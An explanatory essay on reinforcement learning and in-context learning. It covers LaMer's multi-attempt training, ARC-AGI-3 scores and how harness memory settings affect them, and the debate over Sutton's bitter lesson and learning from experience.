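The discount factor $\gamma$ determines whether exploring increases the expected reward. Suppose a model has up to three attempts at a task and stops when it succeeds. A cautious strategy succeeds 40 percent of the time on each attempt. An exploring strategy uses the first attempt only to gather information, then succeeds 90 percent of the time on each later attempt. With a reward of 1 for success and $\gamma = 0.6$, the expected discounted reward is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.24 + 0.36 \times 0.144 \approx 0.60$ for the cautious strategy and $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.36 \times 0.09 \approx 0.57$ for the exploring one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values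 are about 0.73 and 0.88, so training would favour exploration.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), Minesweeper and Webshop (a simulated online shop where the agent has to find a suitable product). The comparison below is with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO and the best ordinary method they tried. The numbers are the percentage of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts.

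| Task | Training | One attempt | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

The agent with ordinary training gained almost nothing from extra attempts, probably because it kept making the same moves. When the researchers sampled many attempts at the same problem, its attempts varied the least. The LaMer agent did worse on its first attempt at Minesweeper and Webshop and much better afterwards, as one would expect from an agent that gives up some early reward for information. AdA, the XLand agent, never learned to do this.

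Ordinary training used 24 separate attempts per task and LaMer used eight groups of three, so the gain did not come from more data. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the attempts in a group have to run one after another. The best discount depended on the task, with 0.6 working well for Sokoban and Webshop and 0.9 for Minesweeper.

Jiang and colleagues also varied what the agent could remember from earlier attempts. The small model did best with only its reflections. It solved 80.5 percent of Minesweeper boards within three attempts this way, compared with 69.5 percent with only the records of its attempts and 74.4 percent with both. Reflections alone also worked best in Sokoban and Webshop, though the margin over having both was tiny in Sokoban.

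To test unfamiliar tasks, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of chore in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, and tested them on two others. The LaMer agent completed 81.0 percent of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1 percent after ordinary training. On tasks that involved moving two objects, it completed 50.2 percent, compared with 36.0 percent. It also kept an advantage when they added boxes to Sokoban and mines to Minesweeper. But cooling an object in a fridge is much like heating it in a microwave, which was among the training chores. Jiang and colleagues claim only that their agents generalize to harder versions of the training tasks and to fairly similar tasks.

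Fahim Tajwar and colleagues (2025) took a different route to the same ability. They trained models on recorded attempts in many environments, which resembles Algorithm Distillation. Large developers may also be doing something like LaMer without calling it meta-learning. A software agent that works for hours runs the program, reads the error and tries again, so one long task contains many attempts. If the agent gets a reward at the end, training strengthens whatever helped it learn from the early failures. Ortega and colleagues had said something like this could happen by accident.

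### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests for this kind of learning directly. Its puzzle games are played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, without being told what these actions do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player has discovered in earlier ones. The games contain no text and avoid resemblances to existing games. Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. On that basis it says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, although the average tester did less well.

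The score measures how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model earns

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, and nothing if it doesn't finish. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total, so a model that finishes only this level, with three times as many actions as the baseline, scores $\left(\tfrac13\right)^2 \times \tfrac1{15}$, or about 0.7 percent. Very low scores therefore don't mean that a model achieved nothing at all.

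When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16 percent for that model on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard test and 99.9 percent on another version, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

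Some of the early difficulty probably came from reading the grid rather than learning the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026), which introduced a set of text games without instructions, also rewrote five of the public ARC games, replacing the grid with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 percent on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level of all five. The rewritten games were only approximate copies, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, and the public games are easier than the ones ARC Prize uses for scoring.

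### What the harness changes

A harness is the program that connects a model to the game. It sends the model each new screen, passes its moves back and controls which parts of the past the model can see. The standard ARC harness is the same for every company's model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent with it, and in July OpenAI investigated why in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only the moves and brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. So the model had to work out much of the game again at each turn.

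OpenAI changed two settings. It let the model keep its reasoning between moves, and instead of deleting old material, it used compaction, in which the software summarizes a long history and continues from the summary. The table shows the effect on several models. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures are for the public games, and the others are for games that ARC Prize does not make public.

| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
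|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The last two rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that ARC Prize announced on 4 December. It lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on the standard harness, with 81.2 percent. The report appeared on a small news site, so these scores are less certain than the September ones. An Austrian press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms the date and part of the separate competition's results, but does not cover the commercial models.

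Both settings are available to every customer and can be used for any long task, so the gap between the columns does not mean that OpenAI gave its model hints about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, rejected harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that all users can have.

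The standard harness resembles OpenAI's experiment of wiping the robot hand's memory, so the higher score, obtained with the memory features, is arguably the better measure of what the model can learn within one interaction. The standard score measures how well the model does when it has to choose which notes to keep. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra produces little or no hidden reasoning to keep, yet it still scored 96.7 percent with the memory features and 35.2 percent on the standard harness. The handling of the long history therefore probably matters a great deal too.

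TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized a widespread comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, since only Astra had the memory features. Without those features, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in under two months, which is still a very large increase.

With the memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. A model that understood a game's mechanics usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more trial and error than people even once they could solve the games. Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it had developed for the games, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the next steps of its plan. In a more elaborate setup that let it run code, it also wrote small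 programs for individual games, such as one that solved mazes and another that predicted the movements of guards.

It is harder to know how unfamiliar the games were. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could defeat such a benchmark without seeing its test games, by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then training on the successful reasoning. The paper suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, intentionally or not. In one test, Gemini 3 referred to the benchmark's colours by their usual numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering.

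Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the separate ARC competition by scoring 72.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a system that runs offline. The competition uses a different set of hidden games, so this score is not directly comparable with Astra's. But it shows that a system built for this benchmark can score high, so a high score cannot by itself prove general learning ability. Such preparation can also be narrow. In the foundation's early tests, a harness that researchers had designed around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another.

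ARC Prize says Astra's result is a major advance but not proof of AGI. The games are turn-based, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal. Most take a person only a few minutes.

### Longer games and new worlds

Commercial video games test learning over a longer time, but they make it harder to separate learning from prior knowledge. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed while seeing only the screen, and that it won a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after its training data ends. Pokémon is among the most thoroughly documented games on the internet, and the original Slay the Spire has many written guides, so the model could bring a lot of relevant knowledge to both.

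*SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepMind agent that acts in many 3D games through a keyboard and mouse. The agent is built on the language model Gemini, follows spoken or written instructions and explains what it is doing. DeepMind trained it partly on recordings of human play. It could carry out instructions in games it had not trained on and in worlds generated by Genie 3. The earlier XLand agents needed a purpose-built world and rewards that a program could compute, whereas SIMA 2 started with Gemini's knowledge of things like trees and ladders.

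DeepMind also let SIMA 2 practise in a new game without human help. Gemini proposed tasks and judged the agent's attempts, and the next version trained on the experience. This turned a game with no built-in reward signal into a training environment, which could help with the shortage of environments. But the agent improved because its weights changed between versions. DeepMind acknowledged that the agent had a short memory within a session and struggled with long tasks.

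### Learning that lasts

When an ARC game ends, the model's memory is cleared and it loses everything it worked out, as the bandit players and the robot hand did. Only the outer loop produces lasting learning, and it needs large amounts of data. Most human expertise also lasts but takes much less data to acquire. A new employee gets perhaps a few hundred corrections in the first months and still does the job much better because of them a year later.

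The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this his main objection to forecasts that AGI will arrive soon in a 2025 essay. He had spent many hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, and found that they started at a decent level but he could not train them to improve as he would a person. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away at the first mistake, and writing better instructions for the next student, and he argued that no instructions would be enough. He gave about even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

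John Carmack, the game programmer who founded the AI company Keen Technologies, reached a similar view through reinforcement learning. His test is whether an agent can learn a video game it has never seen in about the time a person would need. In a 2025 talk, he said agents should also learn several games in sequence without forgetting the earlier ones. Neural networks usually do forget them, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, because updates for the new game overwrite the weights the network used for the old one. ARC-AGI-3 covers much of the first requirement for slow, simple games, but it doesn't test the second because nothing carries over from one game to the next.

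Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied to Patel in a 2026 interview that continual learning might not be a barrier. A model already knows far more than a new employee, and it can read a million tokens about its current job, which would take a person days or weeks. Models can also keep notes. The LaMer experiments support this to a degree, since the agent did best when it could see only its own reflections, but those notes covered three attempts at a small game. The disagreement is about how much of what people learn at work can be written down. Someone can document the layout of a company's software, but an editor may not be able to write down, at least not fully, their sense of which stories will hold an audience.

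Developers can also update the weights after release. In 2025, Cursor said it was retraining its code-suggestion model several times a day, with a reward based on whether users accepted the suggestions. The model therefore learns from experience through ordinary reinforcement learning, and what it learns lasts. This works because Cursor pools data from hundreds of millions of suggestions a day, and it teaches the model what users in general like. Nobody has shown that a method like PPO can learn much from one person's few hundred corrections without damaging other skills.

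Patel also argued in late 2025 that if the companies expected their models to learn on the job soon, they would have little reason to pay for environments that teach specific skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. Their spending is some evidence of what they expect, but it is not conclusive. A skill trained once is available to every copy of a model, so paying for that training in advance could make sense even if each copy could learn the skill alone.

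### How much of this comes from reinforcement learning?

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. OpenAI has not published an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to measure its effect. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra come from different companies and may differ in their networks, training text, training environments and amount of reinforcement learning, so their ARC-AGI-3 scores don't show how much any single difference contributed.

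Indirect evidence suggests that training on reward matters. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest pretrained models still do poorly on the first ARC benchmark when they answer without reasoning first, and that o1 and o3 were the first to make real progress on it. Both owed their reasoning largely to reinforcement learning. OpenAI also says that it trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so Astra had been trained to use the kind of memory that the adapter restored. Some of the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent may therefore reflect a trained skill in using memory, as well as the memory itself.

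LaMer provides the cleanest measurement, because Jiang and colleagues started every method from the same pretrained model. Prompting alone solved at most 12.9 percent of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 44.1 percent, and training across attempts raised it to 55.9 percent. But these results come from a 4-billion-parameter model on one type of puzzle, and no company has published the same comparison for a leading model on tasks it had never practised.

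## Does the bitter lesson support scaling simple reinforcement learning?

Without such a comparison for a leading model, arguments for scaling reinforcement learning further often rest on history. The usual reference is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by one of the field's founders. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

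### What the essay claims

Sutton gave four cases.

| Field | What researchers built in | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Their understanding of the game's structure | Very deep search on special hardware, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Go | Human understanding, so that the program needed less search | Search combined with a value function learned by self-play, some 20 years later |
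| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s onwards, then deep learning on huge training sets |
| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features | Neural networks that assume little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter all over the image |

Sutton's explanation depends on the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay fixed. Building in knowledge of the task would then be one of the few ways to improve a system, so they do it. This helps at first but later holds the system back, partly because it makes the method more complicated and harder to run at scale.

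Suppose that hand-written rules improve a system as much as ten times the computation would, and that computation per dollar doubles every 18 months. A general method without the rules catches up in about five years and then pulls ahead. Someone who has to deliver a product in two years would still do better to write the rules.

Sutton named search and learning as two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit. He also advised researchers to stop building in what they know about space, objects or other agents, because the contents of minds are too complex to write down. He thought they should build in only the methods that can find such content, because he wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

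None of this implies that a particular algorithm such as PPO will be enough. General methods that used a lot of computation won in Sutton's cases, but that doesn't mean every general method will win with enough computation. The statistical models that beat hand-built speech recognizers were also general, but deep learning later beat them, and a better method could likewise replace PPO. The four cases are also weak evidence about reinforcement learning by itself. The 1997 chess program hardly used learning, the speech and vision systems learned mostly from labelled examples, and the Go programs combined learning from reward with search. OpenAI Five, by contrast, did no search while it played.

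In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton said that the bitter lesson doesn't rule out "fancy algorithms", so long as they scale with computation. This puts him closer to the weak form of the scaling hypothesis, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, than to the strong form.

### Three research programmes

People have nevertheless used the essay to justify three different programmes. OpenAI's early programme was to scale up simple reinforcement learning. Most leading companies now train a network to predict human text, then apply reinforcement learning. Sutton wants agents that learn from their own experience for as long as they run, and he expects them to overtake language models.

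All three avoid hand-written rules about how to think, but they differ over what else counts as building in human knowledge. A strict definition might include the simulators and rewards that engineers design, or the text that people have written. Most objections to the essay, and most of Sutton's own objections to language models, depend on this definition.

### Where the human work goes

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who formerly directed MIT's AI laboratory, replied to the essay within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that these systems still rely on human ingenuity, but in different parts. Convolutional networks recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture because people designed them to. He estimated that learning this from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. He also described a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit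 sign. A person knows that stop signs are red. If engineers teach a network this with millions of labelled pictures, they are still supplying the knowledge through the labels. People also choose the architecture and the training procedure for each problem.

OpenAI Five fits this description because it used hand-designed rewards and scripts for buying items. iGPT supports Brooks's argument about computing resources, since it needed a far larger network than a method designed for images.

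The best answer to Brooks, I think, is missing from Sutton's essay, which doesn't distinguish between kinds of human work.

A method scales if the human work it needs doesn't grow with the number of tasks. PPO meets this standard. The discovery that it stalls with too few parallel environments helps everyone who uses it, while a rule for buying items in Dota helps only in Dota. The environments that companies buy for training agents mostly don't meet the standard, because each new kind of task needs its own environment.

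Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper. He wrote that some chip designers reported the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. With a twenty-year doubling time, the hand-written rules in the example above would keep their advantage for about 66 years instead of five. AI companies made up for the slower improvement in chips by buying many more of them. When their budgets stop growing so fast, built-in knowledge will stay useful for longer.

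*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) argues that adding compute is often neither practical nor optimal, using chess, Sutton's first example. The strongest chess program, Stockfish, runs well on an ordinary computer. It combines a small neural network with a search procedure that its developers have refined for years. But Stockfish is only partly a counterexample to the bitter lesson, because its developers eventually dropped their hand-written rules for judging positions in favour of the learned network.

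In *The Bittersweet Lesson*, the physicist Kyle Cranmer summarizes Sutton's observation as a claim that general methods "eventually" win over bespoke ones. In science, that can take a long time. A laboratory with only a few hundred measurements of a molecule can't rely on a network to learn that rotating the molecule leaves its energy unchanged, so it builds this fact into the network. DeepMind's protein-structure program, AlphaFold, followed Sutton's pattern fairly closely. AlphaFold 2 had a component designed around the geometry of rotations, and AlphaFold 3, which covers more kinds of molecule, replaced it with a more generic one.

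### Does learning from text count?

Training a language model takes enormous amounts of computation and no hand-written grammar rules, so in those respects it follows the bitter lesson. But the text it learns from records what people already know. Anna Rogers, who studies language technology, discussed this as a human-knowledge loophole in a 2026 post for the machine learning conference ICLR.

Sutton's essay can be used to argue for or against learning from text. He counted deep learning as a success in speech and vision, although people had transcribed the recordings and labelled many of the pictures. By that standard, learning from text is acceptable too. But he ended by advising against building AI that contains what people have discovered, and a language model contains a great deal of that.

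In *Richard Sutton*, the transcript of a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models are both a way of using massive computation and a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to perform much better and scale further, which would make language models one more example of a human-knowledge approach that lost. If language models stay ahead instead, people will cite them as a victory for computation, so the bitter lesson can't settle in advance which programme to fund. Sutton also told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about 70 years of history and needn't hold for the next 70.

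Sutton's other objections go beyond the essay. He argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He also argued that it has no goal, so it gets no feedback in ordinary use about whether it said the right thing. Patel answered that reinforcement learning gives language models goals, such as solving math olympiad problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because a system can work out the consequences of each step by computation, whereas it has to learn how the physical world behaves by observing it.

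Sutton drew too sharp a distinction between predicting people and predicting the world. Text includes match reports, laboratory results and error messages, and predicting these well requires some grasp of what tends to happen. But a model that only reads them does not choose actions and see their results.

Sutton was also sceptical about breadth, and his argument applies to all three programmes. He said that training makes a network solve the problems it has seen, but when several solutions are possible, nothing in the algorithm favours the one that carries over to new problems. When a network does generalize well, he said, it is because researchers tinkered until it did. If he is right, more compute would improve PPO on its training tasks without making it general. XLand's results suggest that training on a wide enough range of tasks can produce some of this generalization, though people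 had to define the range.

### The era of experience

Sutton set out his alternative with David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Their paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), divides recent AI into periods. In the "era of simulation", agents mastered games such as Dota 2 and tasks such as solving a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. These were closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, and the methods didn't carry over to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined rewards. Training on human data then gave agents broader abilities, but they lost the ability to discover things for themselves, as AlphaZero had discovered new strategies in chess.

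Silver and Sutton argued that agents could regain this ability without losing breadth if they acted in the real world over long periods and learned from the results. For example, a health assistant might follow a user's sleep and activity for months. Its reward could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and the user's satisfaction could be used to adjust that combination over time. By contrast, an expert who judges the advice before seeing its results can reward only what experts already believe. To illustrate this limit, Silver and Sutton imagined an agent that had learned from human reasoning 5,000 years ago. It might explain physical events by spirits, and more text from the same period wouldn't correct it.

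Some of this resembles OpenAI's early bet. Silver and Sutton thought existing technology was a strong enough foundation, "with appropriately chosen algorithms". They also cited their 2021 argument, made with two colleagues, that maximizing a single reward in a rich enough environment might produce broad intelligence. But that argument is about the agent's goal, not its algorithm, so it could be right even if PPO proved inadequate.

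They also wanted researchers to return to several older ideas in reinforcement learning:

- value functions that can learn from a long stream of experience before its outcome is known
- exploration that finds behaviour very unlike what people do
- models of the world that let an agent plan
- ways of reasoning over longer stretches of time than single actions

Neither PPO nor GRPO includes a world model, and both explore mainly through the randomness of the policy. OpenAI Five is evidence that reasoning over longer stretches of time does not require a special method.

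Sutton's original argument applies less well to learning in the real world. More computation lets an agent play more games of Dota, but it can't make a patient recover faster. Silver and Sutton acknowledged that a drug trial takes time no matter how capable the system that designed it, and they thought this might slow AI's self-improvement. Many copies of an agent can collect experience in parallel, and a learned world model can help them learn more from it, but doubling computation doesn't automatically double the supply of real-world experience.

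### Is human data a bad place to start?

Patel asked Sutton why developers shouldn't start from a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton said this isn't wrong in principle, but in practice it "has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that researchers become attached to the human-knowledge approach and are then overtaken by more scalable methods.

The results in Go support him. AlphaGo first learned from human games, and AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, beat it. But "always" is too strong. AlphaStar did far better at StarCraft when it started from human games, and R1-Zero started from a pretrained language model. AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's own examples, also began with human data. This DeepMind system, which achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, trained on about 100,000 formal proofs written by people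 before generating about 100 million more.

The difference is likely due to how rare the first successes are. When two random players play Go, one of them wins, so every game provides a signal, but an untrained network will almost never write a correct proof.

Andrej Karpathy questioned the comparison with animals in *Animals vs Ghosts*, an essay he wrote after the interview. Sutton had said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Karpathy replied that animals don't start from scratch. A newborn zebra can soon run because evolution has already given it much of that ability, and it would not survive if it had to start from random twitches. He described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution, and its product as more like a ghost of human writing than an animal.

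Patel defended a stronger connection. In the interview he compared predicting the next token to reinforcement learning over a very short horizon, and in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other. The comparison can be made exact for a single token. Suppose the model gives the correct token probability $p$. Prediction changes the weights in the direction $\nabla \log p$. If the model instead guesses a token $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, and earns a reward $r(a)$ of 1 for the correct token and 0 for any other, the average update is

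$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a) = p\, \nabla \log p$$

The average push from reward has the same direction as the push from prediction, but $p$ times the strength. It is half as strong when $p$ is one half, and 50,000 times weaker when $p$ is 1 in 50,000, roughly the value for an untrained GPT-2.

Next-token prediction stops being equivalent to reinforcement learning once actions affect what happens next. A training text continues the same way whatever the model guessed, while the course of a game or a conversation depends on what the agent did. This is Sutton's point that predicting tokens doesn't influence them. The reward in the formula is also for matching what a person wrote, so the model can't learn from it that the person was wrong. Patel's argument supports starting with human data, and Sutton's is strongest against relying on human data alone.

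By 2026, Sutton had stated his position more mildly. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and that they have conflicted only in practice. He expected future robots to start from copies of earlier robots rather than from nothing. Khurram Javed, his former student, said in the same interview that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, but he objected that the model stops learning when people begin to use it.

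Silver took a harder line in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, calling human data "a kind of fossil fuel" that had provided an amazing shortcut and comparing systems that learn for themselves to renewable energy. Patel had already answered Sutskever's earlier version of this comparison. He wrote that fossil fuels run out, but using them was not a dead end, because industrial societies could hardly have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels.

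### A learning rule that nobody wrote

If researchers should build in methods of discovery rather than discoveries, that advice might also apply to PPO, because people designed its advantage estimate and clip by hand. DiscoRL, by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, tests whether an automatic search can find a better learning rule.

Many agents play different games at once. Besides its policy, each agent outputs several sets of numbers whose meaning nobody has specified. A second network, the meta-network, reads a stretch of the agent's outputs and rewards and produces a target for each output. The agent then changes its weights to move closer to the targets. So the meta-network plays the role that the advantage formula and the clipped objective play in PPO. In simplified form, the two kinds of update are

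$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta\, D(\text{targets}_\eta,\ \text{outputs}_\theta), \qquad \eta' = \eta + \beta\, \nabla_\eta\, J(\theta')$$

Here $\theta$ stands for an agent's weights and $\eta$ for the meta-network's, $D$ measures the mismatch between outputs and targets, $J$ is the reward the updated agent earns, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The second update adjusts the meta-network toward targets that would have earned the agent more reward. A rule found this way changes the agent's weights, unlike the inner loop of an RL² network.

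Oh and colleagues reported that the discovered rule beat the best hand-designed ones on Atari games and also worked well on games not used in the search. This supports Sutton's advice about discovery. It counts against PPO as the final method, because a search with enough compute and varied environments found a better rule for these games.

It doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do without human design. The researchers chose the form of the meta-network, gave the agents some outputs with a fixed meaning, such as an estimate of each action's value, and used a conventional reinforcement learning method to run the search. The rule also resembles human designs in that it uses an agent's later predictions to correct its earlier ones, as PPO's value function does. The tests used games, so they don't show whether a discovered rule would beat GRPO on a large language model, or PPO with a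 million parallel environments.

### Two companies, two versions of the argument

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company to pursue learning from experience. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London (Fortune, 2026). He said in a blog post by NVIDIA, a chipmaker working with the company, that researchers had largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what people know. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reported that the company had raised $1.1 billion in April and that Oh would run its reinforcement learning. Kahn took Oh's role as a sign that the company would also try to automate the search for better algorithms.

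Its investors describe the plan in terms that recall OpenAI's early bet. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin wrote that the system would have "No pre-training. No imitation" and would learn from its own actions in a world built to teach it. This is an investor's announcement, and the funding shows confidence in Silver rather than evidence that the approach works.

Oak Lab, the company Sutton founded with Javed, starts from the opposite view of human-built simulations. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the real world is vastly more complex than any agent, so any simulation of it is microscopic by comparison. When the interviewer mentioned self-driving cars that had trained mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build and correct the simulator. He said agents should learn from simulators, but ones they make themselves. On this view, the Dota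 and robot-hand projects also depended on human knowledge, because people built the worlds their agents trained in.

Sutton and Javed also think that current algorithms are inadequate for learning from a single stream of experience, because they cause catastrophic forgetting. They propose two changes. One gives every weight its own step size, so that

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha_i\, g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the usual gradient for weight $i$. The system learns the step sizes $\alpha_i$ as well as the weights, and most of them become tiny, so a new example changes only the weights that should change. The other, called continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights during training, to replace the variety that a network normally has only at the start. Javed said that developers couldn't simply apply these methods to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from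 scratch.

If they are right, adding compute to PPO as it stands will not be enough, and Sutton's lesson doesn't imply otherwise. They also expect results to get worse before they get better, which Javed said is why large companies with products to sell won't try it. The expected dip makes the approach hard to judge by current benchmarks. Stronger evidence would be an agent that kept learning from one stream of experience for months without losing old skills or, for Silver's version, one that acquired something like language or mathematics without learning it from people.
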